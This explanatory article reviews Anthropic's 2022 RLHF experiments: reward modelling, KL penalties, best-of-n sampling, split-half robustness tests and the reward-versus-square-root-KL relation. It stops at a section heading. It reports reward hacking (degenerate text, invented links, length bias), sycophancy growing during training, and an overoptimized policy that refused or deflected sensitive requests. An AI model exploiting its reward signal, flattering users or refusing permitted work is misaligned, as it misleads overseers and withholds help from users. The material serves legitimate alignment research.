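# Reward, KL divergence and weekly retraining: what Anthropic's 2022 RLHF experiments found and how the findings have held up

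## What the 2022 experiments built on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains to produce responses that the second one scores highly. The second model is the weak point because it approximates human judgment from a limited number of comparisons. Training will push the first model towards whatever scores highly, including responses that people would dislike.

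In April 2022 a team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes applying this method to a dialogue assistant. Among other results, the paper reported that reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, that larger scoring models are harder to exploit, and that retraining about once a week on fresh comparisons gives better assistants. All three findings relied on methods that researchers, mostly at OpenAI, had developed over the previous five years.

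### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts from comparisons because people struggle to give consistent scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at first asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the changing model's output. The team switched to asking which of four texts was best.

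A reward model turns such choices into a number. It is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single score r for a response to a given prompt. Training fits the scores to the human choices through a logistic formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

For each comparison, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the person chose. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 percent and about 2.3 if it was 10 percent.

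If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will split evenly between them. If A scores one unit higher than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73 percent of people choosing A. A gap of two units gives 88 percent and a gap of three gives 95. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. Bai and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's mean score on a held-out dataset from its scores, so that they could put different models on one plot.

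Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared the reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Elo uses powers of ten and a scale of 400 where the reward model uses powers of e, so one unit of score equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A lead of that size means a 73 percent win rate, and a lead of 100 Elo points means 64 percent. Bai and colleagues used Elo for what crowdworkers chose and raw scores for what their models predicted, which distinguishes the two in their plots. They also warned against adding gaps together, because even if A's two-unit lead over B and B's two-unit lead over C are both correct, A may lead C by less than four.

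The last step is the reinforcement learning. The model in training is called the policy, because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It writes a response, the reward model scores the finished text, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more likely. PPO limits how far any one update can shift the probabilities. Many small updates still add up, so most teams also charge the policy for its total distance from the initial policy, meaning the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. In the Anthropic experiments the full reward was

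total reward = preference-model score − λ × D_KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

where "preference model" is Anthropic's name for its reward models, λ sets the size of the charge and D_KL is the KL divergence.

Using the raw score as the reward is a convention, and Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "no good reason" for it beyond its use in earlier work. Moving a response from zero to one unit above some reference adds as much reward as moving it from three to four, although the predicted win rate climbs from 50 to 73 percent in the first case and only from 95 to 98 percent in the second. The policy therefore keeps gaining reward long after people would have stopped noticing much difference.

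### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The KL divergence compares two probability distributions. For a policy π and an initial policy π₀ it is

D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one good and one bad, and the initial policy gives each half the time. After some training, the policy gives the good one 75% of the time. The divergence is then 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), which is 0.30 − 0.17, or 0.13 nats. A policy that always gave the good response would have a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum possible in this example.

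A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so researchers sample responses from the policy and average the log ratio over them. A divergence of 4.6 nats means that a typical response from the policy is about a hundred times as likely under that policy as under the initial one. Much of the later argument uses the square root of the divergence, written d, which is 0.36 in the two-response example.

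*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons for penalizing the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier removed the penalty while rewarding story continuations that an automatic classifier judged positive, and the policy produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

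The weight given to the KL penalty varies a great deal between teams. Stiennon and colleagues set their coefficient to 0.05 for their final policies, which ended 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, so the penalty reduced their reward by 0.7 and 0.9 units. Bai and colleagues set theirs, λ, to 0.001. Their divergences typically stayed below 100 nats, which puts the penalty under a tenth of a unit, and they thought it might be "wholly unnecessary". The penalty therefore barely constrained Anthropic's policies and had little effect on the relation between reward and KL divergence in those runs.

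There is a much simpler way to optimize against a reward model. Draw n responses from the initial policy, score them all and keep the best. This is best-of-n sampling, which Bai and colleagues call rejection sampling. It needs no training, and it has a standard formula for its distance from the initial policy:

D_KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If every possible response is ranked by score, and u is the share of the initial policy's probability that lies at or below a given response, then u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the initial policy. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so the log ratio of the best-of-n density to the initial one is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u over best-of-n draws is −1/n, which makes the KL divergence ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512, so multiplying the number of samples by eight adds roughly two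 nats.

The formula implicitly assumes a smooth ranking, in which no single response has a noticeable share of the probability. The two-response example violates this assumption. Best-of-2 sampling fails to give the good response only when both draws are bad, so it gives the good one three times in four, and the true divergence is the 0.13 nats worked out above. The formula gives 0.19. At n = 64 it gives 3.2, although the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence and that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest single response. The formula is therefore nearly exact at moderate n for a paragraph of free text, where δ is tiny, but it can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

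Papers do not all calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling the same way. Bai and colleagues put best-of-64 at ln 64, or about 4.2 nats, which is about one nat above the standard figure because it leaves out the second term. Policies at the same KL distance from their starting point are also not necessarily equally optimized. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, people judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point.

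### Retraining before 2022

Collecting new comparisons while the policy improves is as old as modern RLHF. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better behaviour. Throughout training, the team collected comparisons of new clips from the current agent and refitted the reward model to the growing set of comparisons.

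To find out whether this mattered, they trained some agents only on comparisons collected at the start of training. These agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The early clips came from an unskilled agent and showed only part of what earns reward in the game, so the reward model learned only that part. Careless labelers can't explain the result, because in these tests a program supplied the comparisons from the game's real score.

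Ziegler and colleagues brought the question to language, with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their offline condition used comparisons of the initial policy's text alone. In the online condition labelers kept judging text from the current policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times in the course of a run. For continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style it made no difference: labelers split 50–50 on the first task and 48–52 on the second. For summarization they preferred the online policy, by 65 to 35 on news articles and by 64 to 36 on Reddit posts. (The paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit, in conflict with its own results table.)

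That evidence is only suggestive, because training runs varied considerably and repeating them with human labelers was expensive. On the Reddit task, a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 in 60 percent of comparisons, which is hard to explain except as noise. The online setup also damaged the data, because some of a poor labeler's answers had often already gone into the reward model by the time a quality check identified that person. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be a better compromise to collect comparisons in batches and keep the reward model frozen between them.

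Their summaries had another problem that fresh comparisons would not have fixed. The policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and on Reddit posts labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries 96 percent of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model can therefore match labelers' preferences closely and still reward summaries that the researchers did not want.

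Stiennon and colleagues used the batch approach the next year, again on Reddit summaries. They trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected so far, and the later batches included summaries from policies optimized against the earlier generations. They reported having no systematic plan for which policies to sample. The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) includes the clearest early test of what happens when optimization goes too far. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and a reward model is open to the same problem. The team trained a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models with weaker and weaker KL penalties, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries.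 With more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. At a divergence of about 250 nats, nearly every summary followed one template, in which somebody "stubbornly postponees" something and the text ends in "pls halp". The same thing happened when the team optimized ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, except that quality peaked sooner and at a lower level. Researchers call this effect overoptimization, but they did not publish formal curves for it until October 2022.

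So both retraining on fresh feedback and the danger it addresses were known before Anthropic's paper appeared. Bai and colleagues applied the loop, previously used for summaries, to open-ended conversation and ran it roughly weekly. The need for comparisons of the current model's own output remains a practical difficulty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it as one of two main challenges with preference data, along with the cost and complexity of collecting it.

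### Anthropic's models and data

Bai and colleagues worked with seven language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. They trained preference models and policies at all seven sizes. They trained each preference model first on ordinary language modeling, then on ready-made comparisons from sites such as StackExchange and Reddit, and finally on the crowdworkers' comparisons, with a single pass over the data at each stage.

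The initial policy was a "context-distilled" model. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier written a long prompt of example dialogues that makes a plain language model behave like a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Context distillation trains a model to respond without the prompt as it would have with it. The 2022 paper measures every KL divergence from the context-distilled model, so the figures include only the change due to reinforcement learning and exclude the earlier change from raw language model to rough assistant.

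The human data came from crowdworkers' written conversations with the models. At each turn the interface showed two candidate responses, from either the same model or two different ones, and the worker picked one to continue with. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. The team dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

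Anthropic's researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing rather than their agreement with the researchers. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80 percent of the data. The researchers later found that they agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had reached 77 percent with closely supervised labelers on a narrower task. Anthropic's preference models therefore learned the preferences of a fairly small group, with whom its researchers only partly agreed.

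The comparisons came in three tranches, according to which models wrote the responses.

| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-n from the context-distilled model, usually n = 16, scored by a preference model trained on the base tranche | 52,000 | 2,000 |
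| Online | A succession of RLHF policies over about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Bai and colleagues call the first two tranches the static dataset, and most of their experiments use only that. For reinforcement learning, they took 137,000 prompts from the static dataset and had a large language model write 369,000 more like them. During training, the policy wrote one response to each prompt rather than carrying on a whole conversation.

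The make-up of the data limits what the experiments can show. Nearly all the responses came from 52-billion-parameter models, so smaller policies write text unlike most of what the preference models trained on. The team attributed some unstable runs with small policies to this mismatch. Red-teaming conversations were designed to move towards harm, so they contain few examples of a good answer to a harmful request. The online tranche has no red-teaming comparisons, so the evidence for weekly retraining covers only helpfulness.

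## The 2022 test of whether larger preference models are harder to exploit

A robust reward model's scores would match people's preferences even on responses quite unlike those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues did not expect theirs to be that robust, and they wanted to know how far a policy could push up the score before it stopped tracking quality. The direct test is to save copies of the policy during training, have crowdworkers compare them, and check whether the workers' preferences match the scores. But this requires new human data for every run, which is slow and expensive to collect, so to compare preference models of many sizes, the team used a check that needs no new labels.

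### Two preference models from one dataset

The test resembles evaluating a classifier on held-out examples. The team split the static dataset into halves of about 70,000 comparisons each and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model, the train preference model, and scored its responses with both that model and the other, the test preference model. If the policy improves in ways that people would recognize, the two scores should rise together. If it exploits a quirk that the train preference model learned from its half of the data, the train score should rise while the test score lags behind.

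OpenAI researchers had used a similar method four months earlier. *WebGPT* (2021), their paper on a model that answers questions by searching the web, describes a 175-billion-parameter "validation" reward model trained on a separate split of the comparisons. It predicted human preferences well for best-of-n sampling with up to 64 answers, but the researchers limited that finding to cases without reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues used the same kind of model to evaluate policies trained with reinforcement learning, so the earlier finding offers little support for their approach.

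The Anthropic team ran the experiment as two scans over its seven model sizes, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In the first scan, policies of every size trained against the same 52-billion-parameter train preference model. In the second, each policy trained against a train preference model of its own size. The team scored every policy throughout training with test preference models of all seven sizes, which makes 49 evaluations per scan.

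Some settings differed from those in the rest of the paper. The policies could write at most 32 tokens per response (roughly 25 words) instead of 128, and the learning rate rose gradually over the first 25,000 samples.

In all cases the train and test scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, then separated, with the test score lower. Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF becomes gradually less robust as scores rise, and that larger preference models are more robust than smaller ones. The first conclusion follows fairly directly from the separation of the curves, but the second needs more argument.

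The policy may still be improving when a gap opens between the train and test scores. If the test score is rising, only more slowly than the train score, further training helps, but by less than the rise in the train score. The split-half experiment is better at showing when the train score starts to overstate the policy's improvement than at showing when to stop training.

### Errors that both halves share

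Each score can be written as a sum:

train score = human judgment + shared error + error peculiar to the train half

test score = human judgment + shared error + error peculiar to the test half

"Human judgment" here means the score that would correctly predict what people choose. Reinforcement learning pushes up the whole first line. Subtracting the second line from the first removes both the human judgment and the shared error, so the gap between the scores reflects only the errors specific to each model. Suppose a policy gains three units on the train preference model. Two are real improvement, 0.7 comes from an error that both models make, and 0.3 comes from an error specific to the train model. If the error specific to the test model doesn't change, the test score rises by 2.7. The gap therefore grows by only 0.3, although the train score overstates the improvement by a full unit.

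Bai and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that the experiments "are not conclusive" because the two preference models may fail in correlated ways. There is good reason to expect this, since both models shared their early training on ready-made comparisons and on general text, which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put at 400 billion tokens. Their training differs only in the last stage, when each learns from its half of the crowdworkers' comparisons at a hundredth of the learning rate used for general text. Both halves also come from the same small group of workers, who followed the same instructions and judged text from the same models.

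The researchers told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A preference model trained on either half of the data could learn the same error, that a link makes a response better. A policy that invented links would then gain on both scores, which would look like robust improvement in the experiment.

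The team found a related weakness when it tested a 52-billion-parameter preference model, the largest size it had, on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written themselves. The model, trained on the static data, chose the better response 86 percent of the time, but it was confidently wrong in three cases. In all three, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst, somebody asks how American presidential elections work, and the preferred answer describes the Electoral College fluently but says that it has 270 members and that a candidate needs 250 votes to win. The real figures are 538 and 270. Bai and colleagues suggested that the model did badly because people had written these responses, while all its training examples came from language models. They concluded that their preference models were not adversarially robust.

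Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is another candidate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined an Anthropic assistant trained against a 52-billion-parameter preference model and found that two of three measured forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, while the third showed no clear trend. If people tend to reward agreement, a second sample of their judgments will contain the same tendency. A larger preference model may not remove it either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared three public reward models, the largest roughly ten times the size of the smallest, and found that they favoured sycophancy on a similar share of prompts.

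The 32-token limit probably also reduced how much the policies exploited the preference models. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that longer responses accounted for much of the gain in reward, mainly because the reward models had learned a bias towards length from the preference data. A policy that has to stop after 25 words can't exploit such a bias very far. Without the limit, the experiment might still not have revealed the problem, because preference models trained on both halves of the data would probably have scored long answers higher.

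On the other hand, each preference model was trained on only half the static data, and a model trained on fewer examples should have more quirks of its own. A preference model trained on the full dataset would probably have remained reliable for somewhat more than 150,000 samples.

### How the preference models did on ordinary responses

Before using the preference models for reinforcement learning, the team measured how well they predicted crowdworkers' choices on comparisons held out of training. For models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons in the static data, they fitted a formula:

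accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preference model gives the higher score to the response the worker chose. The paper doesn't state the logarithm's base alongside the formula, but it uses natural logarithms for KL divergences.

On that reading, 4,000 times as many parameters, the whole range from 13 million to 52 billion, adds 0.007 × ln 4,000 = 0.007 × 8.3, or 5.8 percentage points. With 80,000 comparisons, accuracy climbs from 65.7 to 71.5 percent. Ten times as much data adds 0.015 × ln 10, or 3.5 points. (With base-10 logarithms the gains would be only 2.5 and 1.5 points.) Doubling the data therefore buys about as much accuracy as multiplying the parameters by 4.4. Two OpenAI teams had published comparable estimates:

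| Study | Task | Gain from doubling comparisons | Gain from doubling parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| *WebGPT* | Answers to questions, with references | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpful dialogue | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

The estimates disagree about whether size or data matters more, so the Anthropic formula is unlikely to hold for other tasks. It did not hold for all the datasets Bai and colleagues tried. When they trained preference models on the OpenAI summarization comparisons, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters and followed no simple trend. They wondered whether this was because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

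Larger preference models were thus better judges of ordinary responses, though a very large increase in size improved accuracy only modestly. This is a reason to expect them to be harder to exploit, but accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual ones that a policy may find. A more accurate reward model also doesn't always train a better policy, according to experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025).

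Bai and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether people prefer the higher-scoring response as often as the score gap implies. Preference models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming data were slightly under-confident, so people preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores implied. The team took these results as grounds for trusting the scores as rewards, at least for responses like those in the training data.

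Preference model accuracy fell when Anthropic's researchers looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. They suggested that sophisticated answers may be harder to tell apart and that the dataset contains fewer of them to learn from. They also noted that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, which would lower the accuracy of even a perfect preference model. If two responses differ by 0.2 units, the logistic formula predicts that only 55 percent of people will choose the higher-scoring one, so a model that always picks that response will be right 55 percent of the time.

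The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration. Bai and colleagues still wrote later in the paper that preference models become "less calibrated at higher scores", and cited the calibration study. That study plots accuracy against the gap between two scores and against the threshold, but neither plot compares predicted with actual preference rates among high-scoring pairs. The claim is plausible because good answers are scarce in the data, but the split-half experiment supports it better than the calibration plots do.

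### A policy that overdid harmlessness

The paper's clearest example of overoptimization came from ordinary use of the method. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This made the assistants much less useful.

The team trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against a preference model of the same size. They tracked the policy's scores separately on helpfulness and red-teaming prompts and compared them with the range of scores in the human comparison data. The scores stayed well within that range on helpfulness prompts, but on red-teaming prompts they reached the upper tail, where the preference model had seen few examples. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too far for harmlessness and probably not far enough for helpfulness.

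The researchers blamed the way they had collected the data. A policy can score well on a red-teaming prompt just by recognizing that the request is harmful and saying that it can't answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful. The researchers wanted the assistant to act like a "hostage negotiator" who explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the person out of it, but their red-teaming data contained few such replies. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

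In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, in *Constitutional AI*, attributed the evasive replies to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasion. For new comparison tests, they told workers to prefer the response that engaged with the request when both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, harmlessness ratings fell late in training for policies trained on the old human labels. The team suspected that these policies were growing steadily more evasive. The new instructions account for part of the decline, because they penalized the evasion that the old labels had favoured.

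The same paper replaced human harmlessness labels with judgments from a language model following written principles. This nearly eliminated evasion, but some overtrained policies became too harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts.

The split-half experiment can miss flaws that both halves of the data share, as the evasive policies show. If workers reward refusals throughout the dataset, the preference models trained on each half will both learn to reward them, and the train and test scores will rise together as the policy refuses more. Comparing the policy's scores with the range in the data revealed a problem that comparing two preference models could easily have missed. The preference model that scored the policy was as large as any the team had, so its size had not prevented the problem.

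### Does the experiment isolate size?

In the paper's appendix, Bai and colleagues inferred from the test preference models that larger preference models are more robust. After 200,000 training samples, they compared how test models of each size scored the seven policies. The larger the test model, the more its scores rose from the weaker policies to the stronger ones.

The result shows that a large preference model is better at telling policies apart. It doesn't show how well the model would resist exploitation, because no policy was optimizing against the test models.

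The larger models' higher accuracy may also explain part of the wider spread of scores. The fitted formula gives accuracies of 65.7 percent for the smallest model and 71.5 percent for the largest. If both models are calibrated and each gives all its pairs the same score gap, the gap must be 0.65 units for the smallest model and 0.92 for the largest, which is about 40 percent more. Subtracting each model's average score doesn't remove this effect, because it shifts all of a model's scores equally and leaves their spread unchanged.

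Comparing the two scans gives better evidence, because policy size stays fixed while only the preference model changes. An 800-million-parameter policy, for example, was trained once against a 52-billion-parameter train preference model and once against a train preference model of its own size. When a 52-billion-parameter preference model judged the policies, those trained against smaller preference models eventually performed poorly, as one would expect if small preference models are easier to exploit.

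The judge, however, was the same size as the preference model in the runs that scored best. Two models of the same size that share their early training probably have more errors in common than a large model and a small one. A policy that exploited the errors of one 52-billion-parameter model would then keep more of its gains when another scored it than a policy that exploited an 800-million-parameter model. The comparison therefore favours large preference models by an unknown amount. The experiment used no human judges, who would have removed this bias.

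The second scan alone cannot show whether a difference between its small and large runs comes from policy size or preference-model size, because the two rise together. The two scans cover only 13 of the 49 possible pairings of a policy with a train preference model. In both scans, the 52-billion-parameter policy is paired only with a preference model of its own size. This gap is unfortunate because, of all the policies, that one produces writing most like the comparison data.

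Every comparison that varies the preference model with a fixed policy therefore uses a smaller policy, whose text the preference models were less well trained to judge. A small preference model might be especially inaccurate on unfamiliar text, so its disadvantage could be smaller with a 52-billion-parameter policy, but the scans can't show whether it is. The team also cut some unstable runs short.

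The evidence from 2022 makes it likely that larger preference models are harder to exploit, but it doesn't measure by how much or rule out the other explanations. In one of their two scans, Bai and colleagues changed policy size along with preference-model size, and in both they relied on a closely related judge. Six months later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton kept the policy fixed, varied only the reward model, and found that larger reward models resisted optimization better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which reports their results, notes that Bai and colleagues had varied policy size as well.

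## The linear relation between reward and the square root of KL divergence

For the split-half runs, Bai and colleagues also plotted each policy's preference-model score against d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. The curve was close to a straight line for much of training. On such a line, a policy's score has risen twice as much by d = 4 (16 nats) as it had by d = 2 (4 nats). The team reported the same pattern in all its RLHF runs.

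The lines were also roughly parallel for policies of different sizes trained against the same 52-billion-parameter preference model and scored by the same judge. The policies started with different scores, but each gained about the same amount for a given increase in d.

The linear relation did not hold for the unstable small policies or for policies trained against small preference models. The paper is also inconsistent about how long the relation lasts. According to its summary of results, it holds for "much of RLHF training", but a figure caption mentions only the early phase.

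Bai and colleagues gave no slopes for these lines and no measure of how well they fit, which matters because many curves that flatten out look straight when plotted against a square root. Gao and colleagues later saw proxy reward rise in much the same way, but a straight line did not fit their best-of-n scores well, "despite visual similarity". The vertical axis also shows a model's score rather than a human judgment. In Gao and colleagues' simulated experiments, true reward leveled off and then fell while the proxy reward was still rising.

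A KL penalty could in principle shape such a curve, but Anthropic's (λ = 0.001) was too small to do so. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their runs and still found that proxy reward eventually grew roughly linearly with d. Some later teams have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training reasoning models, omits it because such models move far from the initial policy anyway.

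### Deriving the square root

Bai and colleagues explained the line with a short argument about small changes. They gave it in two sentences, but it is easy to write out. Let the new policy be

π(y) = π₀(y) × (1 + εg(y))

where g(y) is positive for responses that become more likely and negative for those that become less likely, and ε is the size of the change. Both sets of probabilities must add up to one, so g averages to zero under the initial policy.

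The average reward is a sum of each response's probability times its score. Changing the probabilities by an amount proportional to ε therefore changes the average reward by an amount proportional to ε:

gain in reward = ε × (average of g(y)r(y) under π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of (1 + εg) ln(1 + εg) under the initial policy. For small x, ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, so the quantity being averaged is about εg + ε²g²/2. The first term averages to zero, which leaves

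D_KL ≈ ½ε² × (average of g² under π₀)

The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the policy has not changed, so it has no first-order term and grows with the square of a small change. Reward does have a first-order term, because the initial policy has not yet been trained to maximize reward and there is no reason to expect reward to be at a maximum there. Doubling a small change therefore doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the divergence, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. The argument would fail for a policy that had already finished training against the same reward model.

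The same algebra gives the slope, which Bai and colleagues did not work out:

gain in reward ≈ √2 × ρ × σ × d

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores of the initial policy's responses, and ρ is the correlation between those scores and g. Reward increases more per unit of d when the initial responses vary more in score and when the change in probabilities correlates more strongly with the scores.

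The earlier two-response example illustrates this with numbers. The initial policy gives a good or a bad response with equal probability. The good response scores 1, the bad one scores 0, and training makes the good one more likely.

| Probability of the good response | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.142 | 0.70 |
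| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.287 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.607 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.833 | 0.60 |

From the first row to the third, the gain increases by a factor of 4, the divergence by a factor of 18, and d by a factor of about 4.3. The slope formula gives √2 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.71, which closely matches the first two rows.

Bai and colleagues concluded from the straight lines that most of RLHF training stays in the region where the change is small. The table gives reason to doubt this. At 0.9 the policy gives the bad response only a fifth as often as it did at the start, which is a substantial change, but the curve has bent by only about 7 percent, too little to notice in a noisy plot.

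The curve can also bend upwards. Suppose the good response starts with a probability of 1 percent. Raising it from 1 percent to 2 percent gains 0.16 units of reward per unit of d, and raising it from 1 percent to 50 percent gains 0.39. Reward therefore grows more than in proportion to d, even though the policy is still choosing between the same two responses.

The derivation also assumes that g stays the same while ε grows, so that training keeps moving the policy in one direction. If the direction changes, the slope can change too, even when the policy has barely moved. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise its KL divergence without affecting the reward.

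One of their measurements fits the small-change account well. Without a penalty, the KL divergence of their policies grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as it would if the policy moved at a steady rate in a fixed direction. Their proxy rewards fit the account badly, because they curved at low KL, where a small-change argument should work best, and became roughly linear only later.

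### Whether tens of nats can be a small change

Anthropic's policies typically stayed below 100 nats, a range that allows very large changes. At 30 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about ten trillion times as likely as under the initial policy. The series expansion above is useless at that distance when applied to whole responses.

It may still work for individual tokens. The log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, each conditioned on the text before it, and *UpSkill* (2026) uses this sum as the KL penalty for a response. A divergence of 30 nats averages about 0.9 nats per token over 32 tokens, the maximum length in the split-half runs, and about 0.23 over 128 tokens, the limit in Anthropic's other runs.

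Small changes can add up when a response involves many choices. If a response consists of 100 independent choices, each like the one in the table, and its reward is the sum of their scores, the divergences also add up. Moving every choice from 50:50 to 60:40 adds 2 nats of divergence and 10 units of reward. Moving them all from 50:50 to 90:10 adds 37 nats and 40 units. The gain divided by d falls only from 7.0 to 6.6, so the line stays nearly straight out to tens of nats.

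This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reward is roughly a sum of contributions from separate choices, but a preference model scores the finished response, and one false statement can spoil an otherwise good answer. The second is that the change is spread fairly evenly over the tokens. Even if it is, 0.9 nats per token is too large for the argument to work, since the KL divergence from a 50:50 choice can't exceed 0.69 nats.

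Recent work on reasoning models suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model's next-token probabilities unevenly across a response. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In responses to competition mathematics problems, the probabilities had barely changed at more than 83 percent of token positions in one version and more than 98 percent in the other. When the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the original model's responses, accuracy rose progressively towards the trained model's level.

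Some of the decisive changes come at the start of a response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that the divergence between a trained model and its base model peaked at the first two tokens. Responses from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 were much more likely to contain careful reasoning if they opened with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Forcing the base model to open that way raised its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

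In the researchers' own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this kind of opening from 0.14 to 0.65. By the two-outcome formula, that shift accounts for at least 0.68 nats. This is far less than the totals in Anthropic's runs, but it is a large change to a single choice that affects the rest of the response. These studies rewarded correct answers rather than human approval, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF. Even so, they cast doubt on the assumption that a response's total divergence consists of many small, similar shifts.

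How to read a plot also depends on whether KL is counted per token or per response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the divergence as an average over the states a policy visits, which for a language model means per token. Bai and colleagues appear to have measured it per response, since they put best-of-64 sampling at 4.2 nats. If every response has the same length, switching between the two only rescales the axis, and a straight line stays straight. If responses get longer during training, as they often do in RLHF, per-response KL grows faster than per-token KL, and the two curves have different shapes. The 32-token limit kept this effect small in the split-half runs.

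### The comparison with rejection sampling

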